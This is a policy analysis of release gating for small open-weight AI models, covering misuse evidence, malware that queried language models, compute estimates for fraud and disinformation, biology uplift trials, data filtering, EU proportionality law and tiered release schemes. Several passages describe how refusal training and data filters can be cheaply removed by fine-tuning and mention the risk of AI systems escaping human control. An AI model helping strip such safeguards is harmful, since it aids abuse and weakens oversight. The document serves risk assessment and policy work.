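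The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which works to find and remove child sexual abuse material online, has recorded a steep rise in AI-generated material. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF put 65% of the AI videos in its most extreme category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. AI material was still a small share of what its analysts handled.

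These figures don't show how much of the material came from small models. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* points out that the count also depends on where analysts look and what the public reports. It also says that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025.

The evidence about the tools is better. Offenders adapt existing image generators with small add-on models, which they can make on an ordinary home computer, share easily and use offline. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 such models on a single dark-web forum, including some trained to depict identified victims of abuse.

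Children are reporting more images that they believe are fake. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* counts 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the images may have been made with ordinary photo editing, and not all met the legal definition of abuse material.

Release gating could have prevented some of this harm. A developer can keep sexual images out of an image generator's training data, and testers can check how easily someone could adapt the model for abuse. But release gating does not apply to an offender who makes an add-on for a model that is already public. In March 2026, the UK Parliament was considering a bill that would criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child sexual abuse. The offence would apply to generators of any size.

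### LameHug and PromptLock

Two pieces of malware that used open-weight language models made news in 2025. LameHug was part of a real attack, while PromptLock was a university prototype.

CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from Ukraine's computer emergency response team, describes an attack using a program called LameHug. The attackers emailed the program to government bodies from a hacked account. It collected information about infected computers, searched them for documents and sent the documents it found to the attackers. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

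Google calls the same program PromptSteal. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes it as the first malware the group had seen querying a language model in a live operation. The model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which is just above the limit for a small model. The malware used a hosted copy through Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens.

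The model contributed little. It wrote short commands to gather information and copy files, and a programmer could have put those commands in the malware in advance. The attack shows that hackers will use a model of about this size, but it doesn't show that the model made the attack possible. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google considers such malware to be at an early stage but is closely watching PromptSteal's use of an open model.

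In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. According to Infosecurity Magazine, PromptLock used a local copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a clearly small model, to write malicious scripts, and ESET had not seen it in any actual attack. Two days later, ESET learned that the program was a research prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET then said this supported its view that PromptLock was a proof of concept, as Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) reports.

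*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) concludes that "modest open-weight models" can carry out an attack, from exploring a computer to writing the ransom note. However, the prototype worked under controlled conditions and did not try to spread to other machines, survive a restart or use advanced methods of avoiding detection, all of which would matter in a real attack on a company.

The public record probably understates misuse of small models. When Google found experimental malware that called Gemini, a model it hosts, it could disable the accounts and other resources behind the malware. Nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's laptop in the same way, and Puri notes that reports of AI-assisted crimes rarely name the model. CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed on Hugging Face under "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals someone has removed. That count includes models of every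 size and doesn't show what people use them for.

### Puri's study of 5,000 models

Because the record is so limited, Puri tried to estimate what small models could do. He argues in his paper that policies aimed at large amounts of computing leave serious gaps for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

He first measured how quickly models were shrinking, using the scores of more than 5,000 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. He averaged each model's results on six tests of mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, he took all the models that beat a given average and found the size that separated the smallest quarter from the rest. For models that averaged above 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. The best model averaged 52%.

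Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to do well on such tests. He also had to infer each model's creation date from its file history. His measure could fall partly because people uploaded many variants of one good small model. He consulted the paper's web sources in May 2025, so the tenfold fall probably describes the year ending about then.

Next he estimated how much computing four kinds of campaign would take, basing each on real events.

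| Campaign | Real events | Simulated work |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | Fraudsters took more than $46 million from the technology company Ubiquiti in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 emails |
| Disinformation | About 13,000 automated accounts posted some 65,000 tweets about the Brexit referendum in two weeks | 50,000 to 100,000 posts |
| Voice cloning | Fraudsters imitate someone's voice to ask family or friends for money | A live call with replies in one to two seconds |
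| Sexual deepfakes | DeepNude and its copies | About 100,000 images |

Puri measured how much computing popular small models needed to produce text, images and speech. He then ran many simulations that varied the amount of output and used language models of 2 to 30 billion parameters. He widened his estimates by a factor of ten in each direction to allow for work he had left out and for more efficient methods.

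A single Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, would be enough for most of the resulting estimates. Ten V100s would be enough for even the highest, and Puri says they would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay.

The laptop model shows how little computing a text campaign takes. At two operations per parameter per token, writing 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each would take

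65,000 × 75 × 2 × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

If the laptop produced 20 tokens a second, it would finish in less than three days.

But Puri estimated the cost of producing the material, not whether it would deceive anyone. He concedes that nobody has fully proved models of this size can carry out the campaigns successfully. In studies he cites, people spotted fake faces and synthetic speech from small models only about 60% of the time, so those models seem good enough for some deception. His evidence on phishing is weaker because it comes from Claude 3.5, a hosted model. He argues that open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in a public ranking of chatbots, but that ranking doesn't measure whether their emails would fool an employee.

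The simulations also leave out much of a criminal's work. The phishing campaign assumes that the attacker already controls company email accounts, and a botnet operator needs thousands of social media accounts. A cheaper model makes neither easier to get. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit botnet show how much damage such campaigns can do, but both took place before modern language models existed, so people could run them without AI. To establish a marginal risk, a researcher would have to show that small models make these campaigns more common or more successful.

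### Why a lower compute threshold would catch research first

Puri compared such campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI and concluded that governments would seriously disrupt legitimate work if they lowered computing limits enough to stop the campaigns. He estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that one training run for a system that recommends products or adverts takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹. Generating the botnet's 65,000 posts takes less than either, so a limit low enough to stop the botnet would also stop the protein research.

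Puri goes further and says every ordinary use he studied takes more computing than any campaign. His own figures don't seem to support this, because he estimates that a day of transcription at a call centre with 20 staff takes at most 10¹⁴ FLOP, hundreds of times less than the laptop model needs for the posts. The protein example is still enough to support his main conclusion.

His comparison covers the computing used to run models, while European and American laws count the computing used to train them. Lowering a training threshold would cause a similar problem. Puri's simulated botnet used models with as few as 2 billion parameters, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover university projects.

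Puri accepts that limits on computing can help against threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of automated drones. He doubts they would do much about a disinformation campaign the size of the Brexit botnet, or about a single attacker who uses a model to design a pathogen.

### Small models and political persuasion

Propaganda could become a more serious threat if larger models were much better at changing people's minds. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger models are more persuasive, using 24 language models and 25,982 American adults. The models wrote 720 short messages about ten political issues, such as immigration and health care. Some participants read one of these messages, some read a message by a human researcher, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then said how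 much they agreed with a position on the issue.

A message from a model of average size, 37.9 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of size, so for a model with N billion parameters the estimated effect was

5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N / 37.9).

This gives about 2.9 points for a model with 4 billion parameters, 5.5 for one with 30 billion and 8.4 for one with 300 billion. Each tenfold increase in size adds 2.9 points.

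Hackenburg and colleagues describe the frontier models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The formula suggests a larger gap, but direct comparisons support their description better. Two small models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, were about as persuasive as the study's frontier models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo.

Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently, stayed on topic and argued for the position they had been given. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer had a statistically significant effect. The frontier models already had perfect scores on these tasks, so making them larger would not raise those scores. Small models have improved greatly since 2024, and the gap has probably narrowed.

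None of the models in this research was significantly more persuasive than the human writers, so a small model would help a propagandist more by saving time and money than by improving the arguments. Puri cites the research as evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model was more persuasive than a "human control group", but the control group read no message.

The result applies only to single messages from models not trained to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that larger models were also more persuasive in conversations, and that training specifically for persuasion could make a substantial difference. Anyone can train an open-weight model this way, so its persuasiveness at release may be a poor guide to how persuasive it can become.

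### A biology trial with 153 novices

The case for strict release safeguards rests mainly on catastrophic harm, especially from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

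The tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

AI may still have helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

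The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

The trial included no small models, but if the best models of mid-2025 gave novices at most modest help, the small models available then would very probably have given less. The finding may also apply to small models today. If they still trail the best models by 6 to 12 months on general tests, and if the same lag holds in biology, which is unproven, the best small models should now be roughly as capable as the models in the trial.

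The trial can't rule out a dangerous amount of help. So few people finished the core tasks that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. They also didn't test trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. An attacker might also have more than eight weeks, a model fine-tuned for the task and specialised biological software.

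The trial was also easier than a real attack because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Models have also improved since the trial, so it is a poor guide to what current frontier models can do.

### Frequent harm, rare catastrophes and the gates for each

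A clean record is much weaker evidence about catastrophes than about fraud. If small models caused thousands of successful frauds a year, banks and police would probably notice a change. But if an event that would cause $1 trillion in damage had a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected damage would be $100 million a year, and people could still easily go a century without seeing the event.

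In the same invented example, a model that made the event 1.4 times as likely would add $40 million a year to the expected damage, and one that made it 2.62 times as likely would add $162 million. The trial's range includes both of these effects, as well as no effect. The trial measured success at laboratory tasks, so its figures don't directly give the change in the chance of an attack, but they show how much uncertainty remains even after a careful experiment.

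Some cyberattacks do limited harm, such as stealing documents from one office, while others, such as disabling a hospital network or a power grid, could be catastrophic. The small models in AISLE's tests could recognise a serious flaw in code they were shown, but that is far from carrying out such an attack.

The gates address the two kinds of harm differently.

| Gate | Frequent harm | Catastrophic harm |
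|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Add little if many public models already have the ability | Can reveal a rare and dangerous ability before release |
| Adversarial fine-tuning tests | Show how easily people could adapt an image model for abuse | Show what a determined attacker could get from open weights |
| Training-data filtering | Can remove sexual images from an image model's data | Can remove dangerous biological knowledge |
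| Refusals and content filters | Stop much casual misuse of hosted models | Weak protection once an attacker has the weights |
| Outside review | Can check safeguards against common abuse | Can catch a developer's mistake before publication |
| Staged access | Lets a developer learn from early misuse while the weights stay private | Buys time, but one early user could be enough |
| Monitoring | Lets a host find and ban repeat offenders | May reveal preparations, but only on hosted models |

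Limiting the tools an agent can use reduces common harms, such as mistaken payments, but does little to stop someone who only wants instructions for making a weapon.

Much of the protection against frequent harm has to come from outside the model. Puri suggests software that detects cloned voices, better reporting of incidents and teaching people to recognise AI-generated deception. Like Amodei, he expects biological attacks to be harder to defend against. However, an attacker with a design still needs a laboratory and materials, and governments can restrict access to those whatever the size of the model the attacker used.

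## Whether full gating of a small model passes a proportionality test

Full gating would probably be disproportionate for an ordinary small chat model, because a short test for catastrophic dangers would give most of the protection for far less money. A small biology model may need much more than that test. For an agent on millions of devices, the most useful safeguards apply to the installation rather than the weights.

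Full gating means applying every safeguard a careful frontier developer uses, from capability tests to monitoring. People disagree about how much of a burden this is, how much harm it prevents and whether lighter safeguards would be enough. The proportionality test in EU law sets a standard order for those questions.

### The three steps and the burden of proof

ACA-Europe's *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from an association of European administrative courts, describes a three-step test. A measure must be suitable, meaning that it can achieve its aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would do. Finally, it must be balanced, meaning that its benefits exceed the harm it causes. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2019) stresses that a law must pass separate tests of necessity and proportionality.

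Courts apply these steps more strictly in some cases than in others. Remien (2012), in *Principle of Proportionality*, explains that the EU's Court of Justice has overturned EU legislation as disproportionate only if it was "manifestly inappropriate", while a member state that restricts trade has to prove its case with facts. An EU-wide gating law might therefore survive in court even if it was badly balanced. The stricter standard for member states is more useful for judging whether such a law would be a good idea. Neither standard binds a company that chooses to gate its own models, though it can ask itself the same questions.

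The Court accepts schemes that require advance approval only where a later check would come too late to be effective. The criteria must also be objective and known beforehand, and applicants must have a way to appeal. A later check can work for a hosted model but may well come too late for open weights, so advance approval is easier to justify for an open-weight model of any size.

It also matters whether society can recover from the first incident. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that people should urge pre-emptive action only where waiting for the first warning would be too late. On this view, the risk of a takeover by a superintelligent AI justifies pre-emptive action, but the risk of criminals hacking people with open-weight models does not. Phishing would not justify it either, for the same reason, but help with a pathogen could.

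The precautionary principle can shift the burden of proof. Normally, people who say a product is dangerous must show it, although makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must prove safety first. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, authorities may invoke the principle when a scientific evaluation has identified a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. They may then require the producer to prove the absence of danger, but only case by case, and the measure must still be proportionate. EPRS (2015), the European Parliament's research service, reports that most experts don't think the principle itself calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

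The developer of the 4-billion-parameter laptop model would therefore not have to prove it safe just because someone can imagine a misuse. A failed screening test or a teacher model with a known dangerous ability would be a much better reason to require proof. Even then, "proof" could only mean passing reasonable tests, since nobody can rule out that future fine-tuning will make a model dangerous.

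American courts would ask different questions, including whether the First Amendment protects model weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that it probably doesn't, and suggests aircraft certification and staged drug approval as templates for licensing AI models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unclear and wants free-speech protections in any licensing scheme regardless.

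### Which gates still work after a download

The first step of the test is easy to pass because a measure only has to help in principle, and judges assess it on what lawmakers could have known when they adopted it. Even so, some of the gates are hard to justify at this step for models with open weights.

Refusal training is the weakest safeguard. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 in computing costs. Developers also can't monitor how a model is used once it has been downloaded.

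Capability tests don't make a model safer by themselves, so they are suitable only if a bad result leads someone to delay the release, change the model or keep the weights private. The same is true of outside review. Staged access helps if the developer keeps the weights private during the early stages and is willing to stop the release.

For a small open-weight model, the useful parts of full gating are therefore tests that include fine-tuning, a reviewer or developer who can act on the results, and changes to the training itself. The other gates mostly add cost. A small hosted model can benefit from every gate.

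### The Deep Ignorance experiment

Filtering the training data is the main safeguard that might still work after someone downloads the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test how well filtering keeps out knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a public multiple-choice test of dual-use biology as a safe proxy for that knowledge.

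The data filter had up to two stages. First, a program searched each document for words from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these words passed, and they made up about 92% of the web text used in the main training run. A small classifier could then identify which of the remaining documents were actually about the unwanted topics.

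The strong filter removed every document the word list caught, without using the classifier. The weak filter did the same in the main training run, but used the classifier in a final stage of training on selected, higher-quality text. In that stage it removed about 5% of the documents, compared with 9% for the strong filter. All the models were trained on 550 billion tokens, including one trained without a filter for comparison.

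The filtered models did much worse on the biology test and no worse on unrelated abilities. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training could resist.

The experiment has important limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool.
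- Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped with that problem. But no combination withstood an attacker who used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.
- The models were weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it got half the biology questions right, when guessing would get a quarter. The laptop model trains on 65 times as much text, so whatever a filter misses could teach it more.

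Measuring resistance in training steps can also make it seem stronger than it is. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model. Filtering therefore protects mainly against people who lack the data or the skill. That describes many amateurs but not a well-organised group, and one skilled person could publish a restored copy of the model for everyone else to use.

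A newer method may raise the attacker's cost. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during training as well as filtering it out. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the 6.9-billion-parameter models, which is only a guess, the attacker would still pay no more than about $2,000.

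Filtering passes the suitability step because it makes misuse harder for some people. It is also less restrictive than full gating, since it doesn't require anyone's permission or delay a finished model. However, it can't replace testing, because a developer needs to test the model to find out whether the filter worked.

### Lighter ways to get the same protection

Full gating fails the second step if a less burdensome measure would work as well. The Court of Justice has often ruled that a label would be enough instead of a ban, for example in its judgment on Germany's beer purity law. Documentation, like a label, can help a company choose a model for its payment system, but it does not stop someone who downloads a model to misuse it.

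The strongest alternative to full gating for small models is a short screening test, with a full assessment only for models that fail it. The Court also considers a second inspection unnecessary if a comparable one was already done in the product's country of origin. The same reasoning supports letting a developer rely on clean test results from a stronger teacher model.

Staged access is less restrictive than refusing a release. The developer of a biology model could first offer it as a hosted service to scientists it has vetted, then publish the weights if it finds nothing worrying. For the laptop model, a few weeks of hosted use might reveal common faults but would be unlikely to reveal a rare attacker.

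In DNA-synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and who the customer is. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks better screening software and strict customer checks could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs make biological weapons. He doesn't think these measures would be enough once models can substantially help experts develop new weapons. Screening works whichever model the customer used, including one already public, so a government that wants to protect people from small models should probably fund it first.

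Lawmakers can also ban a harmful use. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. Such bans target one of the best-documented harms from small models without requiring developers of text models to run tests. They do little to deter an offender working offline, who may already be breaking other laws.

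Export controls look less promising. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A compressed 2-gigabyte file that thousands of people have already copied is not such a chokepoint.

These lighter measures make full gating of every small model hard to defend for frequent harms such as phishing and fake nudes. But none of them fully replaces testing for biological weapons risk before publication, because a use ban comes too late and filters and DNA screening both leave gaps. This justifies a test for that particular danger, with full gating only for models that fail it.

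### What gating costs, and who pays

Developers publish little about what their safety tests cost, so the third step has to start from partial figures. The table below uses the laptop model where possible.

| Item | Figure | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| One long simulated cyberattack | About $1 to $85 in model fees, depending on the model | Whoever runs the test |
| Filtering 36 trillion tokens | Roughly $9,000 to $750,000 | The developer |
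| Training again after a filter has failed | About $600,000 | The developer |
| A laboratory trial with novices | 153 people for eight weeks, plus a laboratory | A large developer, a public institute or a funder |
| Delay | Depends on the model | The developer and the people who wanted to use it |

The cost range for filtering is wide because scaling up the Deep Ignorance figures by operations gives a very different result from scaling them by chip time. The classifier used 0.83% as many operations as training the model did, which scales to about 1.4% of the laptop model's training compute, or around $9,000 at Heim and Koessler's rate. But the whole filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half. At Maiwald and colleagues' price of $4 per chip-hour, that comes to about $11,500 for 550 billion tokens and $750,000 for 36 trillion. A developer could probably get well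 below the higher figure, since the word search runs on ordinary processors.

Suppose full gating costs $5 million in testing and delay, an invented figure. That is about 7% of the estimated $70 million cost of a frontier training run with 10²⁶ FLOP, but more than eight times the cost of training the laptop model. A company that charges for a hosted model can pass the cost on to its customers. A university that gives its weights away can't, so it might not publish at all, which would also hurt the people who wanted the model. If 1,000 small developers each had to spend $5 million, the total would be $5 billion, compared with $22.8 million for screening 1,000 models and fully assessing the flagged ones in the earlier invented example.

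### Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

A proportionality test must also weigh the harm that gates might prevent. In 2025, after Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, Greenblatt estimated that releasing models with that ability as open-weight would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year. He called the number very uncertain. The estimate is relative to a world in which no such model is open-weight and hosted models have strong safeguards against this kind of help.

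Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt put the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thought these models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. Those two numbers alone give

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year.

The estimate reaches 100,000 only if the added chance is nearer 0.33% or some of the pandemics are worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt allows for both, and he also thinks one well-publicised attack could inspire others. The estimate depends heavily on how many reasonably competent people want to carry out such an attack, which nobody knows.

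He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that ordinary economic benefits could match that damage, since the open weights would have to raise economic output by around 0.1% to 1%.

Safety research is the benefit that changes Greenblatt's verdict. With open weights, researchers outside the big companies can study a model's internals, fine-tune it freely and use a version that doesn't refuse requests. He also expects open models to make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks both effects would reduce the risk that AI systems escape human control, which he puts at roughly 30%. He expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average.

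Twenty percent of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people is 1.64 billion deaths. A release that cut this total by one part in 16,400 would save 100,000 lives, as many as he estimates the open models would take in a year. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so his conclusion depends almost entirely on his view of the larger risk. If someone expected AI to kill 0.1% of humanity, the release would have to cut that risk by about 1.2% to save as many lives, which is much harder to believe.

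Greenblatt concluded that the benefits of releasing such models probably outweigh the deaths. He still declined to campaign for release, because the deaths would be a great harm to accept for an uncertain gain. He also thought that people worried mainly about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against release. He thought it would be "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to publish such a model unless an impartial and legitimate third party made the decision.

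He would change his mind about models that can greatly speed up AI research or can spread and survive on their own. Giving outside researchers better access to hosted models would also weaken his case for open weights. He thinks developers should at least test for the danger, filter out virology data and push for better DNA screening. He guesses that filtering or similar methods might cut the risk by half or two-thirds.

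The estimate covers any model with a certain ability, whatever its size. A small model with that ability might cause as many deaths as a large one, but it would probably add less to safety research if more capable open-weight models already existed. Greenblatt's argument for release is therefore weaker for small models. But there is no good evidence that any current small model has that ability.

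### A break-even calculation

The following example is illustrative. Let C be the cost of a gate, H the size of the harm, p the chance of that harm which the release would add without the gate, and r the share of that risk which the gate removes. The gate is worth its cost if

p × r × H > C, or p > C / (r × H).

If a gate costs $5 million in testing and delay and removes a tenth of the risk of a $10 billion harm, it is worth its cost when the release adds more than a 0.5% chance of that harm. If the gate removes only a hundredth of the risk, the chance must exceed 5%.

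Open weights can raise the break-even point because they make gates less effective. Refusal training on a downloadable model might remove almost none of the risk from a determined attacker. Keeping the weights private might remove half of it, which would lower the break-even point to 0.1%. Other protections raise the break-even point too. If DNA screening had already removed four-fifths of the risk, a gate that removes a tenth of the remaining risk would be worthwhile only if the release added more than a 2.5% chance, measured before screening.

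A short test can be proportionate for a small model when full gating isn't, because it costs far less. A $2,000 screen that led to the same one-tenth reduction in risk would be worth its cost if the release raised the chance of harm by more than one in 500,000. That figure leaves out the cost of fully assessing the models the screen flags.

With Greenblatt's lower damage figure of $100 billion a year, the $5 million gate would break even at a 0.05% chance that the model has the dangerous ability. However, this calculation attributes the damage done by all such models to one release. If ten equally capable models are already public, withholding the eleventh would prevent much less damage.

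The calculation can't settle the argument, because nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. It is mainly useful for showing that someone who wants full gating for every small model has to believe either that each release adds a substantial chance of disaster or that the gates work much better on open weights than the evidence suggests.

### Three releases

The first release is the 4-billion-parameter laptop model, published as a chat model that anyone can download. Testing it for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, including after harmful fine-tuning, is suitable. Full gating fails the second step of the proportionality test because a short screen would find most of the rare models that need a full assessment. If the model fails the screen, its developer should carry out that assessment before publishing.

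In the second release, a phone maker installs the same model as an agent on 50 million devices. I use the same invented rates as for the shopping assistant: each device's agent takes 10 actions a day, and one action in a million causes damage. That makes 500 incidents a day. At an average loss of $5,000, the damage comes to $2.5 million a day. A $5 million gate that prevented a tenth of it would pay for itself in 20 days.

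But if the phone maker first adds spending limits that cut the average loss to $100, the damage falls to $50,000 a day and the same gate takes 1,000 days to pay for itself. The phone maker will probably have replaced the model by then. Limits on what the agent can do should therefore come first. Staged access and monitoring also work, even though the weights are public, because the phone maker can start with a few thousand phones and push updates to all of them. The phone maker should also test the exact copy it installs, because one fault or backdoor could affect every device at once.

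The third release is a biology model with 1 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of sequences. At Heim and Koessler's rate, its training cost about $4,200, so a $5 million gate would cost over 1,000 times as much as the model. A law requiring the gate for every such model would probably end most open releases by universities. But a low training cost doesn't reduce the harm a dangerous model could do.

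The developer could first ask specialists to briefly review the model's training data and abilities. If they found a serious danger, filtering alone would be a poor safeguard, because Maiwald and colleagues found that people with modest resources and the right data could restore what filtering had removed from protein models. Hosting the model for vetted scientists would protect people better, but some laboratories would lose the ability to run or adapt it privately. That loss is proportionate if the danger is serious and no equivalent tool is already public.

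The four positions treat these releases differently.

| Position | Chat model | Agent on 50 million devices | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter gating for small models | Exempt, or a short test once a frontier model has shown a danger | Exempt from release gates; other laws apply | Exempt under a general compute threshold |
| Same gating at the same capability | Short screen, with full gating if it fails | Same standard, tested with its tools | Short screen from the start, with full gating if it fails |
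| Reach and tool access | Almost no conditions at release | Strict limits and tests for the phone maker | Few conditions, because it has few users and no tools |
| Marginal risk | Publish if existing models are as capable | Judge what the installation adds to existing agents | Hold back if it adds a serious danger |

The biology model is the hardest case for a compute threshold and for a rule based on reach and tools. At 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, it would have been exempt even under President Biden's lower threshold for biological models. A rule based on reach and tools would also exempt it, even though one user could be enough to cause a disaster. The agent is the hardest case for a test of the weights alone, since the phone maker has not changed them.

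### Tiered release schemes

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to combine these positions by setting different conditions for different models. Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, propose the most detailed scheme, which has three tiers. The first, for learning, allows open weights and anonymous use. The second, for research and development, adds registration and usage rules as models become more capable. The third, for frontier systems, limits access to vetted organisations and keeps the weights private.

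They judge a system by its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and demonstrated safety, and assign it the highest tier that any of these indicates. When judging capability at the boundary of the top tier, they would give tests for dangerous abilities more weight than training compute.

Under these rules, the chat model would be in the first tier if its developer offered it for education and in the second if it was for building products. Models in the lower part of the second tier can still have open weights. The phone agent could reach the third tier if it acted for long periods without supervision. The biology model would move up because of its field, whatever its size. These rules fit the three releases better than any single measure does.

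The scheme has a gap, though, because anyone could download the first-tier chat model and turn it into a third-tier phone agent, which uses the same weights. Toh and Jain accept that modified copies of bottom-tier models will escape control because weak models can do limited damage, but a weak model with access to millions of bank accounts could do much more harm. Regulators would have to classify the installation again and hold the phone maker responsible.

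Another rule could undo much of the leniency towards small models. If a developer's safeguards have proved removable, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier until there is better evidence. Safeguards on most open-weight models have proved removable, so a strict regulator could put almost every small chat model in the second tier. The rule would work better if it applied only to models with a dangerous ability that needs safeguards.

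Toh and Jain want public safety institutes or a standards body to run the system. They acknowledge that the system depends on a science of testing that is still young, would concentrate the strongest models in fewer hands, and couldn't stop developers in other countries from publishing.

*Beyond the Binary* puts more of the burden of proof on developers, who should publish weights only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. Applying that rule to every model would come close to the general reversal of the burden of proof that EU precaution doesn't allow. But the proposal is about advanced models. *Beyond the Binary* notes that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face are about 400 times as large as others, and argues against judging them all together. The laptop model would probably be outside the proposal's scope, though the paper also describes size as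 an imperfect measure of risk.

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework instead applies simpler tests to models well below the closed frontier, with red lines that can stop any release. The chat model would get light testing. The biology model could still cross a red line, and its developer would have to test it to find out.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting leading labs from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule after independent risk evaluations. This is one of the least burdensome ways to get models tested, because the obligations would apply only to companies that accepted them in exchange for a benefit. But a university with a biology model has no use for antitrust protection, so the bargain gives it no reason to have the model evaluated.
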